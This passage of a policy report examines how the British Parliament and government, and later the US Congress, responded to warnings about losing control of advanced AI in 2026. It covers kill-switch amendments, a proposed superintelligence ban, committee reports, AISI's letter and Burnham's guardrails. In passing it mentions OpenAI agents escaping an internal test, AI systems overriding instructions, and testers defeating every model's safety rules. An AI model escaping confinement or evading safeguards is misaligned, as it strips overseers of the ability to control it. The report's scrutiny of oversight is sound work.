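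Other peers raised practical matters. Goldsmith pointed out that developers depend on scarce chips and huge data centres, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, said the world first needed a shared definition of artificial general intelligence, because regulation would otherwise always lag behind the technology. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, was more concerned about Britain's growing dependence on American companies whose systems the state can neither inspect nor stop using. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and talked about power cuts and unreliable data instead.

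Leong conceded more than ministers often do, saying that some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030 and that MI5's warning was about responsibility, not science fiction. But he agreed to none of Fairfax's three requests. He pointed instead to AISI's tests of more than 30 models, up to £15 million for research into keeping AI controllable, and Britain's work with other countries on standards.

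On 26 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former health minister, asked about plans to regulate superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that people were still debating how to define it and "whether it is achievable" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### The Lords debate a moratorium

Three days later Hunt asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence, the closest Parliament had come to the treaties that campaigners propose. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister did, five wanted a moratorium or prohibition and five opposed one or thought it unachievable (Hansard, 2026).

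Hunt argued that bad relations between states need not prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, and more than 98% of the world's states have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hunt wanted the government to take Hassabis at his word. Clement-Jones added the example of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years. The protocol did take effect that quickly, but the last countries did not join until 2009.

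Peers cited a British precedent in both Lords debates. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into embryo research. Her committee proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, when they could do so for only about two. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, admired how the committee had settled what people ought to do before they were able to do it. Hunt added that clear rules had given British research an advantage and that other countries had followed them.

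The precedent is a good argument for acting early and for thinking that one country can set an example. It is less helpful for deciding what to ban, because nobody has found a measure of dangerous intelligence that is as easy to apply as the 14-day limit. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and engineer, drew a different lesson from Warnock. He supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence but not a moratorium, which he thought was unenforceable after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. He suggested that the government consult on giving AISI a basis in law and requiring companies to let it test their models.

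Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump would not regulate AI and would probably get in the way of anyone who tried. She preferred requiring British companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Lord Patel, an independent peer, feared that limits would delay medical discoveries and proposed working with countries such as South Korea that had already begun to regulate.

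Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, criticised enforcement most directly. He said that North Korea had built a nuclear bomb even though a weapons programme needs enriched uranium and large, visible plants. He believed superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might develop it while restrictions held the West back. He proposed instead spending heavily on checking models and finding a kill switch, then sharing it with every developer in the world.

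Markham's fear about al-Qaeda does not fit frontier models that need huge data centres, though it would be more realistic if a model were stolen. He was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked for an international one. Ben Spencer's objection in December was more relevant to Hunt's proposal. He told MPs that it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international protocols. If those states might cheat, an agreement needs inspections, but none of the speakers for a moratorium described these in any detail.

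Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected the moratorium. She described the work of AISI and existing regulators, and said that competing in AI would help keep Britain safe.

### An off switch for data centres

The first attempt to put some of this into law was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect important computer systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it in 2026 with ControlAI's help and the support of 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text.

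NC12 would allow regulations that give the secretary of state a last-resort power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it. Before using it, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. someone or something had compromised an important network or information system;
2. an AI system in use at a data centre had caused or contributed to this, with or without a person directing it;
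3. the result was a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line open to the government and practise for emergencies. Operators who failed to prepare would commit an offence. If the government stepped in to enforce those duties, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the intervention or award compensation.

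These preparations may be more valuable than the power itself, since an order to shut down is of little use if nobody at the site has practised carrying it out. The clause also lets a minister switch off one AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running, which matters because the same building may serve hospitals and banks.

But NC12 probably wouldn't apply to a model that its developer was still testing, because it covers AI that is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The power would also be useless against a system running abroad. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* covered a similar proposal by Clement-Jones in the Lords, along with the criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

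ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the clause could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The wording it quotes comes from a provision that would require ministers to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an emergency. One possible cause is AI that can "escape human oversight", including systems described as superintelligent. The provision would not forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

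The Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June 2026. MPs presumably did not add its powers to the bill, since Clement-Jones later asked the Lords for similar ones.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from parliamentary lawyers. It had offered a draft to the prime minister's office and then invited MPs to take it up. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would:

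- ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain;
- monitor and restrict *precursors*, the work that leads towards such systems;
- create criminal offences, with large fines or prison sentences;
- oblige the government to seek an international agreement, with the aim of a global ban.

Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said that if a company built it in Britain, it would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

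The bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, whereas the term usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything. A system counts under the bill if it could seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. A highly capable system that could not get around the authorities would therefore be legal, while an AI agent that was very good at hacking but poor at other tasks might be illegal if it could disable the police or the army.

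This definition makes sense because the danger lies in what a system can do to people, not in how clever it is. But like the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, it needs a proxy that officials can check before training. Sobel's bill uses its rules on precursors for this. Narrow rules would let a company come very close to a forbidden system without breaking the law, while broad ones would stop a lot of ordinary AI research.

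#### The letter to the prime minister

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers, Butler, McDonnell, Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, who was not on ControlAI's list in May, also signed.

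The letter is stronger evidence of what legislators want than ControlAI's statement, because its signers supported a specific ban and asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". All of them sit at Westminster, where ControlAI's original statement had 88 signatures in May. Although the two groups of signers are not identical, the letter's much greater demands do not seem to have deterred many people.

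The government said the bill was not the right approach, which probably meant it would not become law. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but doesn't guarantee the bill any further debating time. The Commons scheduled its second reading for Friday 13 November. On Fridays, Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind other private members' bills, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". The bill had not become law by early December. Its supporters can still use it to show what a ban might look like and to make ministers explain why they oppose one.

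#### Would a British ban achieve anything?

Most frontier training takes place outside Britain, so the ban would do little about most of the danger. Google DeepMind is the obvious exception, but its American owner could move the affected work abroad. Britain might then lose jobs and AISI's close contact with the company without making anyone safer.

Supporters can reply that a ban on superintelligence itself would place little burden on Britain as long as nobody in the country is about to build it. It would also let ministers tell other governments that Britain had already accepted the rule it was asking them to adopt. Only the second half of the bill, the duty to seek an agreement, could deal with developers in the United States and China. Parliament can order ministers to negotiate, but it cannot ensure that other governments agree, and the Trump administration had already rejected global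 regulation. The rules on precursors would be the first to impose a burden, so whether the bill was worth passing depends largely on how strict they were.

### Two committees choose regulation

Two select committees examined AI in 2026, and each concluded that Britain needs a new law and a new regulator. Select committees can question witnesses for months, and the government normally replies to their reports, though it can reject their advice.

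#### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, six days after he introduced his bill. The report followed an inquiry of more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten hearings.

Its main subject is harm to people's rights. It describes sexual deepfakes, profiling that falls more heavily on prisoners from ethnic minorities, software that picks out workers for discipline without good reason, and face recognition in public places. Victims often do not know that AI was involved and cannot tell which regulator to go to. Large developers also use contracts to pass legal liability to the smaller organisations that buy their systems, although the developers are better placed to prevent the harm.

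The report considers loss of control. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that it deals with systems that ignore or override instructions and cites OpenAI's security incident of July 2026. But the committee wanted to ban dangerous *uses* of AI, such as subliminal techniques and the improper use of profiling or biometric data, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The public would have a say in the details. Other systems would face duties that vary with their risk, and everyone in the supply chain, from the designers to the organisations that deploy a system, would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights.

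As chair, Sobel argued for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" and for proportionate rules that target the greatest risks, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. He also wanted a ban on superintelligence, but had to pursue that in his own bill.

#### The business committee's witnesses

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to ControlAI's subject when it opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, as saying that the companies were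 in "disarray" over the rules needed and that officials admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, followed on 18 November. The summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, reports that former staff told the hearings about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. It also reports that the companies promised not to release unsafe models, but that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

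The committee identified ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards:

1. The law does not define unacceptable harm or set thresholds of risk.
2. No public body has a legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. High-risk systems need no independently scrutinised safety assessment before release.
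6. Developers have no duty to report incidents and near misses.
7. The authorities cannot restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed.
9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of these matter directly for loss of control. The fourth covers the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents escape in July, and the eighth concerns open-weight models. A duty to report incidents would also help Britain warn other countries.

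#### Who would decide what is too dangerous?

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks are acceptable. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend a service that nobody could make safe.

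This differs from the proposal in LabourList, which would have made AISI the regulator. AISI currently tests models with their developers' consent, and companies might be less open with scientists who could also punish them. Separating testing from regulation would help preserve that openness. But the regulator would need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on AISI for every difficult judgement.

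The committee presents safeguards as good for business. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also argues that firms will adopt AI more readily if they trust the technology. This gives MPs who care mainly about growth a reason to support the bill, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

The committee asks ministers to publish, within three months, objectives for Britain's G20 presidency, with negotiating priorities, milestones and the names of the ministers responsible. It also asks them to assess the options for a multilateral convention or treaty, and insists that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham was calling for international agreement on human control of AI by the end of November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he had in mind a compact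 rather than a treaty.

#### How their remedies differ from a ban

| Proposal | What it could stop | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 | An AI system or data centre during a catastrophic emergency | After people have begun to use the system | The secretary of state |
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and work towards it | From development onwards | Parliament through the ban, then the courts |
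| Human rights committee | Uses that are incompatible with human rights | From design to use | Parliament and a new regulator |
| Business committee | Training, tests or services too risky to continue | From training onwards | A new regulator, within limits that ministers set |

If OpenAI had run its July test in a British data centre, NC12 would probably not have applied, because the agents were not available to the public and the damage was far from catastrophic. Sobel's bill would have covered the agents only if they counted as precursors. The business committee's regulator could have checked how well OpenAI had confined the agents, and it could have paused the test and required a report afterwards. The committee's proposal is the best suited of the four to the kind of accident that has happened.

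Supporters of a ban worry about an accident so severe that no regulator would get a second chance. The committee's system depends on officials who recognise a dangerous model early enough and are willing to stop a powerful company. A ban would take away some of that discretion, but someone would still have to decide which projects were heading for superintelligence. Parliament could combine the two approaches by creating the regulator now and forbidding a few clearly defined kinds of development, such as AI that improves itself without human approval. The regulator's access to models and incident reports would also show Parliament where stricter limits were needed.

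### How much of this is ControlAI's doing?

ControlAI has been involved at almost every stage. It wrote the statement, helped with Fairfax's speech, worked on NC12, drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter supporting the bill. Nine of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister on 8 January are on ControlAI's May 2026 list, as are eight of the 11 MPs who supported Sobel's amendment. In the 8 January debate, Baroness Ritchie thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings, and Baroness Cass said she could leave out some of her quotations because colleagues had already used them.

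A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these debates and signatures partly reflect how hard ControlAI has campaigned. Members who hear mainly from the group may also get a one-sided view of the science. Some of the estimates that peers quoted had wide ranges or came from old surveys, and few speakers mentioned researchers who think the danger is remote. City AM named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's financial backers. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so his financial interests do not all favour a ban.

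But outside help is normal at Westminster. Backbenchers have small staffs, and campaign groups and trade bodies regularly write amendments and bills for them. Fairfax, Hunt, Foster and Ritchie all acknowledged ControlAI's support in the chamber. AI companies lobby too. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told City AM that they were pressing governments to stall regulation, and that some of them also say AI could destroy humanity.

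ControlAI did not invent the warning. The head of MI5 had given his own, and signatories such as Camrose and Browne had already dealt with technology or national security in government. An MP can also learn about a danger from a campaigner and still reject the campaigner's solution. Sobel, Swayne and Lord Alton of the Joint Committee on Human Rights are all on ControlAI's list, and Alton chaired the committee's February hearing with the AI minister. Yet the committee's report proposes a regulator and bans on particular uses, not a ban on superintelligence.

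## What has the British government done?

Two British prime ministers have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, but neither had passed a law to prevent it by early December 2026. Rishi Sunak gave the warning in 2023 and created an institute to study the danger. Labour then promised binding rules for the most powerful models but postponed them. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told MPs that AI might outrun human control. He wants to secure an international agreement before passing a British law.

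### Sunak's warning

The institute originated in a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis told Sunak that AI was improving faster and would affect government, jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

In a speech that October, a few days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that the three company heads had signed in May. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk yet, and said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody fully understood.

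This reasoning led him to launch the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. Its scientists would find out what the models could do, and laws could come later. Companies agreed to let it test their models, but no law required them to. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told The Star in 2026 that she lay awake over how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

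### What became of Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto went further than Sunak by promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Jackson (2025) explained in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that one of the bill's main purposes was to hold nine companies to promises they had already made to let governments test their models before release.

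By February 2025 ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers hoped to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, suspected the same, and her committee asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation was behind the delay. The government never confirmed this motive, but it fits Britain's decision that month to join the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

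Days after that summit, Kyle told a security conference in Munich that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some observers saw the new name as a retreat from safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But loss of control remained on AISI's agenda. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the text of that speech, says that its scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control".

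The promised bill never appeared. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen argues that Labour abandoned it for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" bill, and that oversight is now split between many agencies that look at safety only once businesses and public services are using AI. Hansen is a critic from the left, but his description of the policy matches what ministers told Parliament in defending it.

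### September 2026: the risk accepted, a ban refused

On 9 September, the day after Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, the Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey asked Burnham about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle the risks alone.

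That month the government also rejected Sobel's bill as the wrong approach, and Burnham focused on diplomacy. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Burnham also said the world must heed warnings from people in the industry that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

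Yet Britain did not join a more specific agreement that was already available, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, led by Finland and Norway. The declaration demanded that AI remain under human control and that developers submit frontier models to mandatory tests before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but not the United States or China.

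Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister who wanted Britain to sign, thought the government was staying close to Washington partly because AISI has special access to American models. Burnham said his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, he said before meeting Donald Trump in New York that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and having no further guardrails. The government was firmer with the companies. Hughes reported that officials told them Britain expected full visibility of new models, and that developers faced a threat of legislation if they were not transparent.

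### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, gave Burnham a much more serious warning. He read two passages aloud to MPs the next day, and the press quoted others. The letter makes these claims:

- AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
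- It is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.
- Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
- If development continues as it is, AI may improve too quickly for people to keep it under supervision and control, and the harm could be significant. The directors believe this but "remain highly uncertain".

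The letter also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report. It added that several authorities and AI companies believed models might already be crossing safety thresholds.

Much of AISI's evidence comes from its tests of hacking ability. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If a model can complete a one-hour task today, models a year from now could complete tasks of almost three hours with an eight-month doubling time, or eight hours with a four-month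 doubling time.

These figures are good evidence that models are becoming better hackers, but they don't measure whether people are losing the ability to control them. AISI's December 2025 report had more direct evidence, which was mixed. Models' success rate in tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI thought models would probably fail to do this in real conditions and had not seen any try it unprompted, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

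Safeguards were also improving. AISI's testers had got around the safety rules of every system they tried, but finding a general method now took several hours instead of minutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the Hugging Face breach seven months later was a real failure of confinement. The directors were right to be uncertain, because they can measure growth in capability far better than they can measure control.

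Some news reports made the letter sound more certain than it was. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributed to AISI the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that Burnham added this comment himself between the two passages he read out.

### What Burnham told MPs

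Burnham was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the select committees question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, whose business committee had called for an AI bill 12 days earlier, asked him about AI that improves AI without people involved. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Burnham wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". He told the committee that AI was at a tipping point "where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", as Associated Press (2026) reported. He also said he did not want to alarm anybody and that AI could bring huge gains in health research and productivity. That evening the government published a two-page letter from him to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

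His central principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in the words of the 10 Downing Street statement. He divided it into four guardrails, which he wants the G20 countries to adopt as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their leaders in November 2027.

| Guardrail | What it would mean | What Burnham left open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer would prove this, and what happens if it cannot |
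| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents count, and how quickly |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who appoints the experts, and whether a company may refuse them |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it from bad actors | Whether developers may still release open-weight models |

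Burnham's testimony to MPs was slightly more specific than the statement. He said that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", an idea that Amodei had also proposed. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could fill some of the gaps.

None of the guardrails gives anyone the power to stop a company, but the law that Amodei outlined in his essay the same day would give it to the authorities. Amodei, whose own company would have to obey the rules, was therefore asking for stricter ones than the prime minister was. This is partly because Amodei was describing a national law, while Burnham needs wording that about 20 governments can accept.

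### Money, a committee and help for other countries

Burnham also announced measures that do not depend on other governments, including a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to oversee the technology's opportunities and safety. The committee should make it harder for one department to pursue growth while another worries about control, but it has no new legal powers over companies.

The Budget added £500 million to the £200 million provided in the last Spending Review. The £500 million has to cover tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so not all of it is spending on loss of control. 10 Downing Street did not say how much would go to each, or over how many years. AISI's annual budget appears to be about $80 million, since the Associated Press put its American counterpart's at about $10 million, or one-eighth as much.

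Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI had already deepened its partnership with the Australian institute in May 2026, and Britain had issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety in June. Few countries can test frontier models themselves, so the offer could give more governments a basis for judging the danger. But AISI relies on developers for access to these models, and it can't share findings about any they withhold.

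### What he did not promise

Burnham acknowledged that AI may become too capable for humans to control and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He did not announce a ban on superintelligence, a pause in training or a date for a law on frontier AI.

Lord Fairfax made three requests in January. Burnham partly met the first, recognition of the extinction risk, when he told the UN to heed warnings of an existential risk, though on 30 November he spoke of "significant harm". He has not accepted the second, a British ban. He is now championing an international agreement, the third request, but his version would let companies continue towards superintelligence under supervision.

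Taken literally, Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control means a developer should not build a system unless it can show that it can control it. But somebody would have to decide when a developer had failed that test and have the authority to act, and Burnham did not give anyone that job.

### An agreement first, or a bill?

When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, would not fully deal with AI's wider problems. The government has set no timetable for a separate AI bill.

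The government has good reasons to begin abroad besides the limited reach of British law. Developers work in many countries and would find one set of standards easier to follow than several. Burnham told MPs that global guardrails would mean everyone was "talking the same language". Britain may also have more influence as host of the G20 if it has not already committed to rules that Washington dislikes, though this reason is inferred from Burnham's diplomacy and he did not give it himself.

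The business committee answered that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham partly conceded the point about delay when he said the world could not wait for the summit in November 2027. Even if the summit succeeds, Britain would still need a law to make companies comply with a political compact. Waiting for an agreement that includes the United States may delay safeguards indefinitely.

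The case for acting now is clearest on access to models. Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold a model from AISI, which a legal power of access would prevent. At the hearing Byrne gave another example, saying Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the new principles, Burnham replied that even people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

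A company can support government intervention and still refuse to hand over a particular model. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A company might respond by keeping a model out of Britain, and AISI could then lose the access that companies now give it voluntarily. The government accepted that risk in September when it threatened to legislate, and the threat would be more believable if a bill were ready.

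When the government considers a danger urgent, it already legislates without waiting for other countries to agree. Its cyber security bill will require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and will also cover data centres. If an AI agent escaped from a developer and attacked a British hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the developer might have no such duty, even if it knew first.

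The policy of waiting therefore makes sense for limits on training, but much less so for access to models and incident reports. Burnham's guardrails already include both, and Parliament could require them of any company that does business in Britain while he negotiates with the rest of the G20.

### What may have moved the government?

AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he praised the minister, Kanishka Narayan, for raising everyone's understanding of AI.

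He named some of the influences on him, saying his intervention had come from AISI and from conversations with the leading companies and other leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman. Like Sunak in 2023, he heard about the danger partly from the people creating it, who also have a commercial interest in the rules. AISI, which does not sell AI, gave him another source, and he credited Sunak with setting it up.

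The cyberattack's role is less certain. In late November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, led the government to take some services offline. Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature indicated the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though he gave no breakdown.

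Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, also quoted in The Week, concluded that only this attack and AISI's letter got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. That plausibly explains the urgency of his language, but he had promised in September, before either of them, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The attack was also a different problem from the one in the letter, since people apparently used AI as a weapon and nothing suggests that a system escaped anyone's control. Ministers saw how much damage capable AI could do, which may have made the danger in the letter easier to believe.

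The effect of pressure from Parliament is the hardest to establish. After the Hugging Face breach, a parliamentary committee wrote to ask ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Burnham about Sobel's bill, and two committees recommended a new law. Byrne said the four principles echoed many of those in his committee's report, and the two sets do overlap on incident reports and independent checks. But these ideas were common by then, and Amodei had proposed some of them in September, so the overlap does not prove that Burnham took them from the committee.

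The timing suggests that MPs had more effect on what Burnham said than on what he was prepared to do at home. On 20 November, the government replied to the human rights committee's call for an AI law by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham warned of a tipping point, but he still would not commit to an AI bill.

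## How has Washington responded?

Any agreement that Burnham negotiates will depend heavily on the United States, which has legal authority over most of the leading AI developers. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have warned that people could lose control of AI, and some of their bills go much further than anything the British government has proposed. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments from the companies and sees AI mainly as a contest with China.

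### Hearings and forums

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He asked for an agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear.

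Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio testified to the same subcommittee in July, and in September Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, meanwhile held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. At the first, he asked his guests, who included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and all raised their hands. A session in December dealt with "doomsday scenarios". But in the plan they published in May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues asked mainly for more research money, at least $32 billion a year, and left any rules to the Senate's committees.

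President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order was not a law, so Trump could cancel it alone, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025.

A few senators had tried to create a more lasting measure. In December 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill dealt with AI that could help people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

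### Compulsory tests: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would require the Department of Energy, which already looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to set up a programme within 90 days to test advanced AI for dangerous behaviour. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden's order used.

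The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require developers of these systems to take part in the programme and hand over details of the model's design and training. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. At the minimum, that comes to $365 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might modify itself in ways that get round human control. If such a system seemed likely to appear, the department would have to give Congress options for dealing with it, which could include nationalisation. Few bills by Republican senators have included the possibility of the government taking over private companies.

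A developer would have to take part in the tests before it deployed a model, but the bill does not require the model to pass them. Congress would decide whether the government should be able to refuse approval after seeing the results and a plan for permanent rules. The ban on deployment before testing would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The programme might still have given officials an earlier look at the model.

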